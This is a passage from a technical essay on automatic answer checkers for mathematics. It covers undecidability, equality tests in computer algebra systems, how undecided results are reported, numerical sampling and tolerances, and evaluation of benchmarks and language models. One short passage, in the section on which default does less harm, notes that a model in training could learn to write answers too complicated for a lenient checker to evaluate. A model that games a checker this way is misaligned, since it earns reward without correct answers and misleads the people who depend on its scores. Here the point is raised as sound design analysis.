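Richardson included ln 2 in the class because in 1968 nobody had yet proved that polynomial equations in whole numbers were undecidable (Yuri Matiyasevich completed that proof in 1970). He relied instead on an earlier result about equations that also contain powers such as 2ᵗ, and he needed ln 2 to write 2ᵗ as e^(t ln 2). Laczkovich (2003), in *The removal of π from some undecidable problems involving elementary functions*, did without both π and the exponential function. He used only functions built from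 whole numbers, x, sin xⁿ and sin(x · sin xⁿ) by addition, subtraction and multiplication, and showed that no algorithm can always decide whether such a function has a positive value. With the absolute value added, the same trick as above makes the zero test undecidable.

### Functions and constants

Richardson's theorem is about identities between functions, where an expression E has to be zero for every x. Many questions ask for a number, so checking the answer means deciding whether two constants are equal. The theorem doesn't apply to that problem, because its proof depends on a variable that can range over all the real numbers.

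If two constants differ, a checker can prove it by computing enough digits of each, but no number of matching digits proves that two constants are equal. Proving equality requires algebra, and the difficulty is knowing whether an algebraic proof exists.

For numbers built with exponentials and logarithms, the answer depends on Schanuel's conjecture, which dates from the 1960s. According to the conjecture, if none of the complex numbers z₁, …, zₙ is a sum of rational multiples of the others, then at least n of the 2n numbers z₁, …, zₙ, e^z₁, …, e^zₙ are algebraically independent, meaning that they satisfy no nontrivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients. Roughly speaking, exponentials would satisfy only the equations that follow from familiar laws such as e^(a+b) = e^a · e^b.

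If Schanuel's conjecture is true, a program can decide whether two such constants are equal by running two searches at once. One computes more and more digits, looking for a difference, and the other looks for an algebraic proof that there is none. One of them must succeed. In the 1990s Richardson described a procedure along these lines and proved that it always stops, unless the input contains a counterexample to the conjecture. Any verdict the program reaches is correct even if the conjecture is false, because the conjecture is needed only to guarantee that the program stops.

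The conjecture also helps with some functions. Laczkovich assumes it in *Elementary functions* to show that an algorithm can decide whether a function has a root in a given interval, provided the function is built from x, sin xⁿ and cos xⁿ without putting one sine inside another.

*SymPy* gives the example of asking whether π + e is irrational. The library returns None, its value for "unknown", because this was an open problem in 2017. A proof of Schanuel's conjecture would settle it. But a checker seldom needs to answer such questions. To reject a particular fraction as the value of π + e, the checker only has to compute both numbers to enough digits.

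### Where equality is decidable

Richardson's class is large, and many smaller classes have reliable tests.

For polynomials with rational coefficients, multiplying out all brackets and collecting like terms gives a canonical form. SymPy's FAQ recommends comparing these forms with the test A.expand() == B.expand(), which returns True for (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1. Unlike with the simplify test, a result of False proves that the polynomials are different. However, expanding can be slow. The polynomials (x − a)⁶⁰⁰⁰ and (a − x)⁶⁰⁰⁰ are equal because the exponent is even, but each has 6,001 terms when expanded.

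A rational function is one polynomial divided by another. Two of them, p/q and r/s, are equal wherever both are defined if the polynomial ps − qr is zero, so this case reduces to the previous one. SymPy's function cancel, applied to the difference of two rational functions, removes all common factors and leaves 0 if they are equal. However, the original expressions may be undefined at different points. For example, (x³ + x² − x − 1)/(x² + 2x + 1) simplifies to x − 1, but at x = −1 the original is 0/0 while x − 1 is −2. A checker normally ignores such points, so a question about where a function is defined needs a separate check.

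STACK compares whole systems of polynomial equations using Gröbner bases, a standard way of rewriting a system, so it identifies x² = 1 and (x − 1)(x + 1) = 0 as equivalent.

Algebraic numbers, the roots of polynomials with integer coefficients, are the most important class for numerical answers. They include every fraction and every number built from fractions by arithmetic and by taking square roots, cube roots and so on, however deeply nested. A polynomial and an interval containing exactly one of its roots are enough to identify that root exactly.

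Suppose the reference answer is √2 + √3 and a model answers √(5 + 2√6). Let x be the reference. Squaring it gives

x² = 2 + 2√6 + 3 = 5 + 2√6.

Moving the 5 to the left and squaring again removes the remaining root:

(x² − 5)² = 24, so x⁴ − 10x² + 1 = 0.

If x is instead the model's answer, then x² = 5 + 2√6, and the second step gives the same polynomial. Both numbers are therefore roots of x⁴ − 10x² + 1.

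That doesn't yet make them equal, because the polynomial has four roots, approximately −3.146, −0.318, 0.318 and 3.146. The wrong answer √3 − √2 is one of them, so a checker that compared only polynomials would accept it. Approximate values can distinguish the roots. Both √2 + √3 and √(5 + 2√6) are about 3.15, so they lie between 3 and 4. The polynomial has exactly one root in that interval, because it rises from −8 at x = 3 to 97 at x = 4 and its slope, 4x(x² − 5), is positive throughout. Both numbers are that root, so they are equal.

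A person would have noticed sooner that both numbers are positive and have the same square, but the longer method works for any two algebraic numbers. It also shows how approximate arithmetic can contribute to an exact proof. The decimals only had to be accurate enough to distinguish roots at least 0.6 apart, and the algebra ruled out any tiny difference between the two answers.

The same method works on Cardano's example. Let t be the difference of the two cube roots. Their product is ∛(108 − 100) = 2, so cubing t gives t³ = 20 − 6t, which rearranges to (t − 2)(t² + 2t + 10) = 0. The quadratic factor has no real roots, so t = 2. STACK's test fails on Cardano's example even though a general procedure can decide it.

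The Wolfram Language implements such a procedure in its RootReduce function, which Wolfram Research recommends for deciding whether two algebraic numbers are equal when the ordinary equality test can't.

A checker can also test equality for some expressions that contain π or logarithms. Because π is not an algebraic number, an expression such as (π + 1)² − π² can equal 2π + 1 only if the same identity holds with a variable in place of π, so the polynomial test applies. The sine or cosine of a rational multiple of π is always algebraic. To compare sums of logarithms of whole numbers, a checker can factor each number into primes, so that ln 12 becomes 2 ln 2 + ln 3, and compare the coefficients.

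### Does undecidability excuse false rejections?

Richardson's theorem rules out a program that always decides correctly whether two expressions are equal within the class of expressions it covers. But it doesn't make any particular pair hard to compare, and a checker only has to deal with the pairs that come up. The lack of a perfect equality test therefore doesn't mean that every checker must reject some correct answers.

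Most answers to competition problems are much simpler than the expressions for which equality is undecidable. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a common source of benchmark questions, accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 999. The problems discussed so far had the answers 1/2, 3√3/4, 83, 2 − √2 and √6P/18. The first four are algebraic numbers, and the last is a polynomial in P with an algebraic coefficient. These five are not a representative sample, but it is hard to think of a competition problem whose answer contains a sine inside another sine. If a checker rejects a correct fraction, root or polynomial, the cause is the program rather than undecidability.

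The excuse is more reasonable for calculus and physics, where an answer can be a formula that mixes exponentials, trigonometric functions and absolute values, but it is easy to overuse even there. Danilov and Turuntaev use Richardson's theorem to introduce the problem of marking students' answers, and report that one computer algebra system could not determine whether 2^x equals e^(x log 2). Both expressions belong to Richardson's class, but the second is the usual definition of the first. A later version of the same system recognised that they were equal, so the obstacle must have been a missing rule in the software rather than the theorem.

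For some pairs no such rule will be available, so the checker will have shown neither that the answers are equal nor that they are different. Richardson's theorem does not require it to return False in these cases.

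## When the checker cannot decide and reports False

An equality test can show that two answers are equal, show that they are different, or stop without showing either. The checker can return only True or False, so it has to report an undecided result as one of them. Many checkers report False, and a correct answer then fails only because the program couldn't prove it right.

The test simplify(a − b) == 0 returns False if the difference simplifies to 7, which proves that the answers are different, but also if it simplifies to a long expression of roots and logarithms that may or may not equal zero.

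### How computer algebra systems report an undecided result

The table compares functions from SymPy, the Wolfram Language, MATLAB and Sage. Sage is a free mathematics system that runs on Python and passes some comparisons to Maxima.

| Function | Example | Result | Undecided results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymPy, == | x(y + z) and xy + xz | False | Don't arise, since it only compares trees |
| SymPy, Eq | x and y | The equation x = y | Remain an equation |
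| SymPy, equals | x(y + z) and xy + xz | True | None |
| SymPy, is_zero | x, without assumptions | None | None |
| Sage, bool | i² == −1 | True | False |
| Wolfram, Equal | ln(√2 + √3) and ½ ln(5 + 2√6) | The equation, unchanged | Remain an equation |
| Wolfram, SameQ | 1 and 1.0 | False | Don't arise, since it only compares form |
| Wolfram, PossibleZeroQ | The difference of the two logarithms above | True | True or False, by a guess |
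| MATLAB, isAlways | 2x ≥ x | 0 (false), with a warning | The user chooses |

Meurer explained the two SymPy comparisons in reply to Robert's (2012) question, *what does Equal and == do in sympy*. Eq(x, y) stays an equation until there is enough information to settle it. Substituting 1 for both x and y turns it into True, and substituting 1 for x and 2 for y turns it into False. Another developer, Chris Smith, recommended equals, which simplifies first and then uses numerical methods. According to the SymPy manual, equals can return True, False or None. Smith added that, at worst, it returns None for an expression that is zero but won't simplify to zero.

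Code that calls equals can easily mistake that third value, None, for False, because Python's if statement treats both as false. A checker that returns True "if a.equals(b)" and False otherwise will therefore reject every undecided answer. Switching on an optional setting, failing_expression, causes the opposite error. In undecided cases, equals then returns, instead of None, the expression it couldn't reduce to 0. Python treats that expression as true, so the same checker accepts every undecided answer.

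Eq is safer in this respect, because an if statement raises an error when given an unevaluated equation. But an equation could still turn into False when it was written to a file and read back. In 2015 Robert noticed that SymPy printed Eq(a, b) as "a == b", and that parsing this text gave False. Meurer replied that the next version would print equations as Eq.

SymPy's is_zero can return None either because the result depends on a variable's value or because SymPy couldn't work it out. SymPy's *Symbolic and fuzzy booleans* describes queries about an expression's properties, such as whether it is positive, which return None for a symbol without assumptions. The function is_zero belongs to the same family. If the reference is x and a model answers 2x, the difference is x, and is_zero returns None because x might be 0, even though the two formulas are different. A checker that accepted every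 answer with a None result would therefore accept 2x for x.

The table's Wolfram Language example compares the logarithms of √2 + √3 and √(5 + 2√6), the pair from the discussion of algebraic numbers. Wolfram Research shows that Equal can prove the original pair equal but returns the equation with logarithms unchanged. A stronger function, FullSimplify, proves the equation with logarithms. Equal can also fail to decide when two numbers differ. By default, it doesn't compute enough digits to distinguish √2 + √3 from √2 + √3 + 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so it leaves that comparison undecided.

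PossibleZeroQ always gives a definite answer, but Wolfram's *PossibleZeroQ* calls it "a quick but not always accurate test". It can wrongly accept a nonzero expression as zero. For example, it may still report zero if someone adds 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to the difference of the two logarithms. The "ExactAlgebraics" setting makes the answer provably correct, but only for explicit algebraic numbers.

MathWorks' *isAlways* lets the user choose what happens when it cannot decide whether a condition holds. By default, it returns 0 and warns that it was unable to prove the condition. The user can instead choose 0 without the warning, 1, or an error. In the documentation's example, 2x ≥ x, the 0 is correct because the inequality fails for every negative x. But MATLAB hasn't proved this, and by default it would also return 0 for a true statement that it couldn't prove. In a run over thousands of answers, the warning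 is useful only if someone keeps the log and reads it.

MATLAB also has two weaker functions, isequal and logical, which return 0 for some true equations because they don't simplify the expressions. MathWorks' *Check Symbolic Equations, Inequalities, and Conditional Statements* compares x + 1 with (x² + 2x + 1)/(x + 1). For this pair, isAlways returns 1, while isequal and logical return 0. The function logical also ignores assumptions, so it returns 0 for sin(2πn) = 0 even if the user has declared n to be an integer. A checker that uses logical will therefore reject some correct answers that isAlways would accept.

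### Why Sage returns False

Sage keeps a comparison as an equation until the user applies bool, which must return True or False. In Moretti and Stein's *Symbolic Equations and Inequalities*, i² == −1 appears as the equation −1 == −1, and applying bool to it gives True. The function that calls Maxima returns False "if it is false or the algorithm for testing (in)equality is inconclusive", according to documentation quoted by cxzhong (2025) in *Make bool method in expression and check_maxima_relation consistent*. Sage can therefore return False for two equal expressions, as an answer to andrewyg's (2021) question *Is it possible to ask sage check symbolic equality* explains.

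This is partly because of Python. Replying to cxzhong, Nils Bruin points out that equality tests in Python are supposed to return True or False, and that so much code relies on them that raising an error isn't really an option. But if every undecided comparison returns False, a == b and a != b can both be false. In cxzhong's example, Sage returns True for y != 0 if y has no assumptions and False if the user declares y real, because the second case goes through Maxima. Bruin sees no reasonable alternative to defining a != b as the opposite of a == b, which would make an undecided pair count as different under both operators.

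Bruin also warns against reading too much into Maxima's own third value, "unknown". Maxima returns it when checking whether x equals x², because the two are equal at 0 and 1 and differ elsewhere. As with is_zero, this result doesn't mean that Maxima failed to tell the two functions apart.

Sage's developers had argued about the default for years. In *should bool(x > 0) be False or an exception?*, Witty (2008) wanted an exception, which stops a program unless other code catches it. His example was a function that returns x if x ≥ 0 and −x otherwise. If the user passes it a symbolic x, Sage can't decide whether x ≥ 0, so it takes the "otherwise" branch and plots −x over the whole range instead of |x|. Witty thought that beginners would gain more from an error message than experts would lose. Didier Deshommes preferred False because programmers would otherwise have to guard every condition against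 an exception. Simon King suggested returning None, but Python doesn't allow bool to return it.

In 2013 a contributor named Eviatar made the change and ran Sage's tests. In 14 files, 119 tests failed, and two more files crashed. Many of the tests failed because they used variables that earlier failed tests should have set. Even so, in February 2015 Jakob Kroeker observed that nothing had happened for more than a year. Kroeker had also pointed out that Sage's separate value Unknown wouldn't solve the problem, because an if statement treats it as false.

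Those are reasons for a general mathematics system to keep its default. But no existing code depends on a new checker's return values, so the checker can call Sage's bool and record a False as "not proved".

### Undecided results in checking code

*Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for identities relating a function's value at one point to its values at randomly chosen related points. For the logarithm, one such identity is f(xy) − f(x) − f(y) = 0. A language model proposes identities and can test them with a tool that parses each one and simplifies it with SymPy. The tool returns True if the result is zero. Otherwise it returns False with a reason, either an error or a failure to simplify to zero.

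The reason is useful because, if an identity fails, the model receives the leftover expression and can often complete the identity by subtracting it. But neither reason proves that the identity is wrong, so the tool's False means only "not verified".

The paper's tables use the word "unverified". Without the tools, Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, proposed 539 identities that passed the check and 172 that failed. With the tools, it proposed 1,628 that passed and 26 that failed. But in the text, Erata and colleagues call the failures "false positives (unverified properties)", which treats them as wrong claims by the model. They checked by hand only the identities that had passed, so the number of true identities among the 172 is unknown.

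Some of the identities that SymPy failed to verify may be correct. Without the tools, Claude Sonnet 4 had one verified and nine unverified identities for the natural logarithm, and twelve for the base-2 logarithm, all unverified. The laws of logarithms are taught in school, so it would be odd for the model to get 21 out of 22 wrong. SymPy may have lacked the assumption that the variables are positive, or its parser may have rejected the model's notation. With the tools, the same model had 24 identities for the natural logarithm, all verified. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model learning, within a run, which identities SymPy can confirm.

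Many checkers don't even return a reason. A common pattern in Python looks like this:

```python
def check(answer, reference):
    try:
        return simplify(parse(answer) - parse(reference)) == 0
    except Exception:
        return False
```

Python runs the code after "try" and jumps to the last line if that code raises an exception. The last line turns parsing failures and timeouts into rejections. It also hides bugs in the checker. A missing import, for example, makes the program reject every answer without an error message, though a single test with a known correct answer would expose the bug. This pattern also disables the safeguards described above. If a programmer uses Eq in an if statement, or sets MATLAB to raise an error for unknown results, a surrounding handler of this kind turns the error into False.

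Timeouts depend on the computer as well as the answer, so the same correct answer might pass on an idle machine and fail on a busy one. Long expressions also take longer to simplify, so the checker will systematically reject more correct answers from a model that tends to leave its answers unsimplified. SciML's *SAT Solving*, the documentation of a tool for the programming language Julia, describes a simple alternative. The tool returns true, false or "nothing", which covers both timeouts and undecidable cases.

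### Which default does less harm?

Danilov and Turuntaev designed their checker for students who practise on randomly generated problems. They argue that an undecided result means "I don't know", and that marking the answer wrong punishes the student unfairly and could damage the system's reputation. They consider accepting such answers slightly less harmful, since nobody is directly hurt and the error mostly goes unnoticed, but they don't think this is a good solution either.

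The argument about fairness is strong when a mark counts towards a grade. It is weaker for practice, because their system sends the worked solution to students whose answers it marks wrong. A student whose correct answer was rejected may then notice that it is equivalent to the one in the solution. A student whose wrong answer passes gets no solution and may go on making the same mistake.

The case for rejecting undecided answers is stronger when the verdicts are used to train a model. An accepted wrong answer earns a reward, so the model becomes more likely to produce similar answers. If timeouts count as correct, the model could learn to write expressions, right or wrong, that are too complicated for the checker to finish. Rejecting undecided answers creates a milder incentive to write answers the checker can handle, which could be harmless or even useful unless the question has no simple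 answer.

The better default depends on how many of the undecided answers are correct. Call this share p, and let R be the cost of rejecting a correct answer and A the cost of accepting a wrong one. Rejecting all undecided answers costs pR per answer on average, while accepting them all costs (1 − p)A. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

p > A/(A + R).

The threshold is one half if the two errors are equally harmful, and three quarters if a false acceptance is three times as harmful as a false rejection.

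The share p depends on what the checker tried before it gave up. SymPy's equals compares the answers numerically, which exposes most wrong answers, so according to Smith, most of those left undecided should be correct. If the checker only tests whether simplify(a − b) reaches zero, the undecided answers include many wrong ones. A parsing failure or an early timeout reveals little about the answer's value. Any single default, True or False, will be wrong for some of these cases.

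### Abstaining and escalating

A checker can also return a third verdict, "undecided", and pass the answer to another test. Danilov and Turuntaev first ask the computer algebra system, and only if it can't decide do they evaluate the difference between the two answers at random points. They reject the answer if any value is nonzero and accept it after a fixed number of zeros. If the arithmetic is exact, this second test never rejects a correct answer. It also runs only on answers that the first test couldn't decide, so it can use a method that would be too slow to run on every answer.

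Escalation has to end somewhere, though. The published procedure discards any point that takes too long to evaluate and picks another. This is sensible for an occasional slow point, but if every point times out, the program never returns a verdict. It needs a limit on the number of attempts, and someone still has to choose a default verdict for cases that reach the limit.

A benchmark needs no default for the remaining cases, because it can give the score as a range. Suppose that all nine false rejections in the earlier example of 100 answers were undecided results. The checker would then report 53 answers accepted, 38 rejected and 9 undecided, for a score between 53% and 62%. This range includes the true figure of 60%, while a checker that reports every undecided answer as False gives 53% with no sign of the problem. The width of the range also shows whether one model has many more undecided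 answers than another, in which case a small difference between their scores means little.

Abstaining is harder in training. The simplest approach is to leave out undecided answers, so they earn neither reward nor penalty. But wrong answers are usually easier to settle than correct ones, because computing digits can prove that two answers differ but not that they are equal. On a question with a complicated answer, the checker might therefore reject all the wrong attempts and abstain on all the correct ones. The model would then be trained only on failures for that question, just as if the checker had returned False every time. In this case, adding a test that confirms even some of the correct answers helps more than abstaining.

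## Testing equality with numbers

A checker that can't simplify the difference between two answers to zero can compare their values instead. It picks random numbers for the variables, evaluates both expressions, and rejects the answer if the results disagree at any point. *ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025), a benchmark of symbolic mathematics, gives an example where this helps. The reference answer to one question is ½√x, but the computer algebra system Mathematica returns e^(½(log x − 2 log 2)). Both equal 1.5 at x = 9, and they agree at every other positive x.

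### How many points are enough

A few random points are enough to test whether two polynomials are equal. A nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots. So if two polynomials of degree 10 are different, their difference is zero for at most 10 values of x, and a random whole number from 1 to 1,000,000 is unlikely to be one of them.

With several variables, counting roots no longer works. The polynomial x² − y, for instance, is zero at infinitely many points. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma shows that random points still rarely hit a zero. Let p be a polynomial of degree d that is not zero everywhere, and let S be a finite set of numbers. If the value of each variable is an independent, uniformly random choice from S, then

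P(p = 0) ≤ d/|S|,

where |S| is the number of elements in S. For x² − y and the whole numbers up to a million, the bound is 2 in a million. The true probability is only one in a billion, since y = x² for just 1,000 of the 10¹² pairs.

Oveis Gharan (2025), in *Schwartz-Zippel Lemma, Perfect Matching*, proves the lemma one variable at a time. Let k be the highest power of the last variable, z, in p, and let q be the polynomial that multiplies zᵏ. Since q has degree at most d − k and one variable fewer, the lemma already applies to it, so q is zero at random values of the other variables with probability at most (d − k)/|S|. If q is not zero at those values, p is then a polynomial of degree k in z alone, and a random z is one of its roots with probability at most k/|S|. The two bounds add up to d/|S|.

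Suppose the difference between two answers has degree 10 and the checker draws whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000. A wrong answer then passes at one point with probability at most 10/10⁶ = 10⁻⁵, and at three independent points with probability at most (10⁻⁵)³ = 10⁻¹⁵.

A checker that tests whether two expressions are equal by substituting numbers for x has to choose those numbers at random. If it always used 1, 2 and 3, anyone could add (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), which is zero at all three, to the right answer and get a wrong one that passes every time.

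Evaluating a polynomial can also be much faster than expanding it. Calculating a value of (x − a)⁶⁰⁰⁰ takes one subtraction and one power. Oveis Gharan's example is the determinant of an n × n matrix, which has n! terms. For n = 20 that is more than 10¹⁸ terms, but evaluating the determinant at a given point takes on the order of n³, or 8,000, operations.

In exact arithmetic, this method never rejects a correct answer. If two expressions are equal, their difference is 0 at every point where both are defined, so the checker finds 0 whichever points it draws. A single nonzero value proves that the answers differ. The method can still accept a wrong answer, whereas the test simplify(a − b) == 0 can reject a correct one but is reliable when it returns True. A checker can use both, accepting an answer if the difference simplifies to zero and rejecting it if the exact value of the difference is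 nonzero at any point tested.

A computer can evaluate polynomials and their quotients exactly, because fractions can represent all the values. Roots, sines and logarithms mostly have irrational values, which a computer has to round.

### Danilov and Turuntaev's algorithm

The lemma doesn't apply to functions such as sines and exponentials, which have no degree, so Danilov and Turuntaev count zeros instead. They use their algorithm when the computer algebra system can't decide whether two answers are equal. Let f be the reference answer minus the student's answer, as a function of one variable. The algorithm draws up to m different random numbers d from an interval [A, B]. It returns False as soon as f(d) is not 0, and True if f(d) is 0 for all m numbers.

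They assume that f is analytic on the interval, which means that a power series represents it near every point. Such a function has only finitely many zeros there, unless it is zero throughout. A truly random real number would therefore almost never hit one. But a computer can draw only from the floating-point numbers in the interval. Let M be how many of these there are, and let k be an upper bound on the number of zeros of f. If f is not zero throughout, the probability that all m points are zeros, so that a wrong answer passes, is at most

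k/M · (k − 1)/(M − 1) · … · (k − m + 1)/(M − m + 1).

If k is less than m, this probability is 0, since the algorithm never uses a point twice and must run out of zeros.

M is usually very large. For example, the interval from 10 to 20 contains about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ double-precision numbers, the standard floating-point type. Even if f had a million zeros there, the probability that ten points would all be zeros is below e⁻²⁰⁰, according to Danilov and Turuntaev. The formula gives an even smaller value, about 3 × 10⁻⁹⁷.

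They also state that the algorithm always returns the correct result when the two answers are equal, because f(d) = 0 for every d. That is true of the mathematical function f, but the pseudocode tests whether the number the computer calculated is exactly 0.

Suppose the reference is 3x/10, the student answers x/10 + x/5, and the algorithm draws x = 11. In double precision, the student's expression gives 1.1 + 2.2 = 3.3000000000000003, while the reference gives 3.3. The difference is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the algorithm returns False. A computer algebra system would settle this pair before the algorithm ran, but the pairs it can't settle tend to be longer, so they involve more operations and more rounding.

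The rest of the paper doesn't deal with this problem. Danilov and Turuntaev discuss floating-point numbers in detail, but only as a grid of points to draw from, without considering rounding in f(d). Their advice to check more points makes the problem worse. If rounding independently makes a correct answer fail at one point in a hundred, a check at ten points rejects about 10% of correct answers. A check at a thousand points, which they consider feasible, would reject nearly all of them.

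Rounding can also make a wrong answer pass. Suppose the reference is x and the answer is x + e^(−x²). Between 10 and 20, the extra term is at most about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so adding it to x doesn't change the floating-point result. The algorithm computes f(d) = 0 every time, even though f has no zeros and the error probability should therefore be 0 according to the formula.

### How correct answers fail at a sample point

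Rounding can make the computed value of sin²x + cos²x − 1 slightly nonzero. In SymPy's *Basic Operations*, the value at x = 1 prints as -0.e-124 instead of 0. The optional chop setting removes such remainders.

The last digits can also change with the software. A mailing-list post, *Precision changes to sin/cos in the next release?*, describes a faster version of sine and cosine in NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work. The new version never returned exactly 1 or −1, and many packages that depend on NumPy had to adapt their tests. A checker that requires exact equality could also change its verdicts after an upgrade.

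Rounding is only one reason a numerical test can reject a correct answer. In each row below, the two expressions are equal under the usual conditions, but a checker could find a disagreement at the point shown.

| Cause | Expressions | Point | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | x/10 + x/5 and 3x/10 | 11 | 3.3000000000000003 and 3.3 |
| Outside the intended domain | log(x²) and 2 log x | −3 | 2.197 and 2.197 + 6.283i |
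| Choice of complex root | √(1/x) and 1/√x | −1 | i and −i |
| Undefined point | (x² − 1)/(x − 1) and x + 1 | 1 | 0/0 and 2 |
| Overflow | eˣ/(1 + eˣ) and 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) | 800 | ∞/∞ and 1 |

The question in the second row may have been meant only for positive x, where log(x²) and 2 log x are equal. At x = −3, log(x²) is log 9, but 2 log(−3) is complex. Sampling only positive values avoids the problem, but, like declaring x positive in SymPy, it also makes the checker accept x when the correct answer is |x|.

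In the last row, e⁸⁰⁰ is too large for double precision. NumPy replaces it with infinity, and infinity divided by infinity gives nan ("not a number"). The verdict then depends on how the programmer wrote the comparison. In Python, nan != 0 is true, so Danilov and Turuntaev's algorithm would return False unless the program had already discarded the point. A test that accepts when |a − b| ≤ 0.001 also rejects the answer, because any ≤ or > comparison with nan is false. For the same reason, a test that rejects only when |a − b| > 0.001 accepts it.

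In *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions*, Greiner-Petter, Cohl and colleagues (2022) measured how often these faults occur. They translated formulas from a reference work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology into Mathematica and tested each one by simplification and, if that failed, with numbers. The numerical test used ten fixed values, six real and four complex, chosen to avoid values that often cause problems, such as 0 and ±1. A formula passed this test only if its two sides differed by less than 0.001 at every point tried.

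The numerical test was itself checked on 1,235 formulas that Mathematica had already confirmed by simplification. It rejected 94 of them, or 7.6%. In 74 of these cases, Mathematica returned "Indeterminate" at some point, and in 5 it returned infinity. Most of the others failed because a test point violated a condition stated only in the surrounding text, which the program couldn't read. Two failures came from a bug in Mathematica.

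All 94 formulas passed at one or more points. Discarding undefined and infinite values, instead of counting them as disagreements, could therefore have reduced the rate to about 1.2%. But these were the easier formulas, since Mathematica could simplify them. Of those it couldn't simplify, 1,784 failed the numerical test and 784 passed. Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute the many failures mainly to missing conditions and to complex functions with several possible values, such as square roots and logarithms.

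Software can differ in which of these values it returns. The inverse cotangent of −½ is about −1.11 in Mathematica and about 2.03 in Maple, another computer algebra system. Both values are legitimate, and they differ by π. A checker could therefore reject a correct numerical answer because the model calculated it in one system and the question's author used the other.

### Absolute and relative tolerance

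To allow for rounding, a checker can accept values that are close rather than identical. If a is the proposed value, b the reference value and ε the tolerance, it can use either of two rules:

- absolute tolerance: |a − b| ≤ ε
- relative tolerance: |a − b| ≤ ε|b|

An absolute tolerance does not scale with the size of the answer. With ε = 0.001, a checker accepts 0 when the reference is 0.00001. But for answers around 10²⁰, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 16,384 apart, so the same checker rejects even the smallest rounding error.

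A relative tolerance adjusts to the size of the answer, but if the reference answer is 0, the allowed difference is also 0, and only an exact 0 passes. The grader in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) therefore allows a relative difference of 5% but accepts anything between −0.05 and 0.05 when the reference is 0.

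Values close to zero can still cause trouble. For example, (x − 1)¹⁰ and its expanded form both equal 10⁻²⁰ at x = 1.01. But the expanded form adds and subtracts terms as large as 260, and in double precision the rounding errors can reach roughly 10⁻¹⁴, which is a million times the correct value and too large for any reasonable relative tolerance. As the web page *Roundoff error* describes, subtracting two nearly equal quantities can leave a large relative error. More digits would help, as would another sample point. At x = 3, the value is 1,024 and the rounding errors are negligible by comparison.

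If the tolerance is too loose, a checker makes the opposite error and accepts wrong answers. One checker that Xin tested allows a relative difference of 10⁻⁴. Xin gave it whole-number answers that were off by one, such as 10,001 for 10,000. An error of 1 is within the tolerance if 1 ≤ 10⁻⁴ × b, or b ≥ 10,000.

| Size of the reference answer | Wrong answers tested | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10,000 | 1,081 | 0% |
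| 10,000 or more | 206 | 100% |

Overall, the checker accepted 16.0% of the wrong answers, but acceptance changed sharply at the threshold. The three other checkers rejected all the wrong answers. The faulty checker compares numbers before it turns to SymPy, so the exact test, which would have distinguished 10,001 from 10,000, never ran. Comparing whole numbers exactly, with no tolerance, would have removed the fault without rejecting any correct integers.

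ASyMOB's checker may have a similar weakness. It evaluates both formulas at five random points and allows a relative difference of 0.002%. Some of its questions contain coefficients of up to ten digits. If a model gets the last digit of a ten-digit coefficient wrong, and that coefficient multiplies the whole answer, the relative error is around 10⁻⁹ at every point, so the answer passes the numerical test however many points the checker uses. The same error in an exponent would change the value much more, and the answer would fail. Shalyt and colleagues also run a symbolic test, but they say they use two tests to prevent false rejections, which suggests that an answer only has to pass one of them.

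The right tolerance depends on the question. A 5% tolerance may be reasonable for an environmental estimate, but for a count it would accept 21 when the correct answer is 20. In the physics benchmark of *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), experts therefore set the tolerance for each problem. This takes more work than applying a fixed rule, but it makes use of what the experts know about the problem.

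Isaac Physics flags an answer for a person to review when SymPy doesn't find two expressions equal but their values at random points nearly match. Human review works for a teaching website but would be slow for a training run with millions of answers.

### A system that checks a model's working

*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, November 2026) applies the method to equations that a language model writes while solving a problem. A program extracts each equation from the text and evaluates both sides at random points, using ASyMOB's numerical comparison. If the sides differ, the program stops the model, deletes everything after the faulty step and adds a short note with the two values. The model then continues from there.

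They use numbers because simplification "may be expensive or unsuccessful for some expressions". ASyMOB provides evidence that simplification can fail. Some of its questions contain complicated expressions that equal 1, built from five harder identities, and SymPy failed to recognise two of the five. The check also has to be fast enough to keep up with the model's writing, and it takes about 22 to 25 milliseconds of processor time.

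The program returns one of four verdicts: "holds", "fails", "not evaluable" or "timeout". Only "fails" interrupts the model, so an undecided check isn't treated as an error. The program also skips equations whose two sides contain different variables, since many of these are conditions to solve rather than identities. This filter would also skip the Isaac Physics example in which a student's formula for F/m contained an unnecessary G.

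On 2,700 problems from ASyMOB, the checks raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, from 62.4% to 68.0%. Two smaller models gained 1.4 and 3.0 percentage points, and all three models wrote 6–7% more text.

These gains don't show how often the program rejected a correct step. Elimelech and colleagues concede that it can reject equations that hold only under a problem's assumptions. If a problem states that x is positive, a model may correctly replace log(x²) with 2 log x, but a check at x = −3 would fail.

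Their figures suggest that many objections did not concern a fatal mistake. They also ran the detector on answers that Qwen3-30B had written without interruption, and it flagged at least 53% of them. Only 37.6% of those answers were wrong, and the detector flagged no more than 72% of the wrong answers from any of the three models. Flagged wrong answers therefore made up at most 27% of the total, so at least 26% of the total, or about half of the flagged answers, were correct. Some of these probably contained a real mistake that the model later corrected, and others a valid step that failed the check. The published figures don't separate the two.

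## How often correct answers are rejected, and at which step

A checker can reject a correct answer because extraction or parsing fails, before it compares anything. Measuring how often each step fails requires many answers known to be correct. Xin produced these by rewriting reference answers without changing their meaning.

### Rewriting the reference answers

Xin started from 4,990 reference answers. Collections of mathematics problems supplied 2,990, and Xin generated the other 2,000 because some forms, such as sets and intervals, are rare in those collections. A program then applied 43 kinds of small change, such as adding a full stop or a line break, replacing a fraction with a decimal, leaving a fraction unreduced, or using a different command in LaTeX, the typesetting language in which models usually write formulas.

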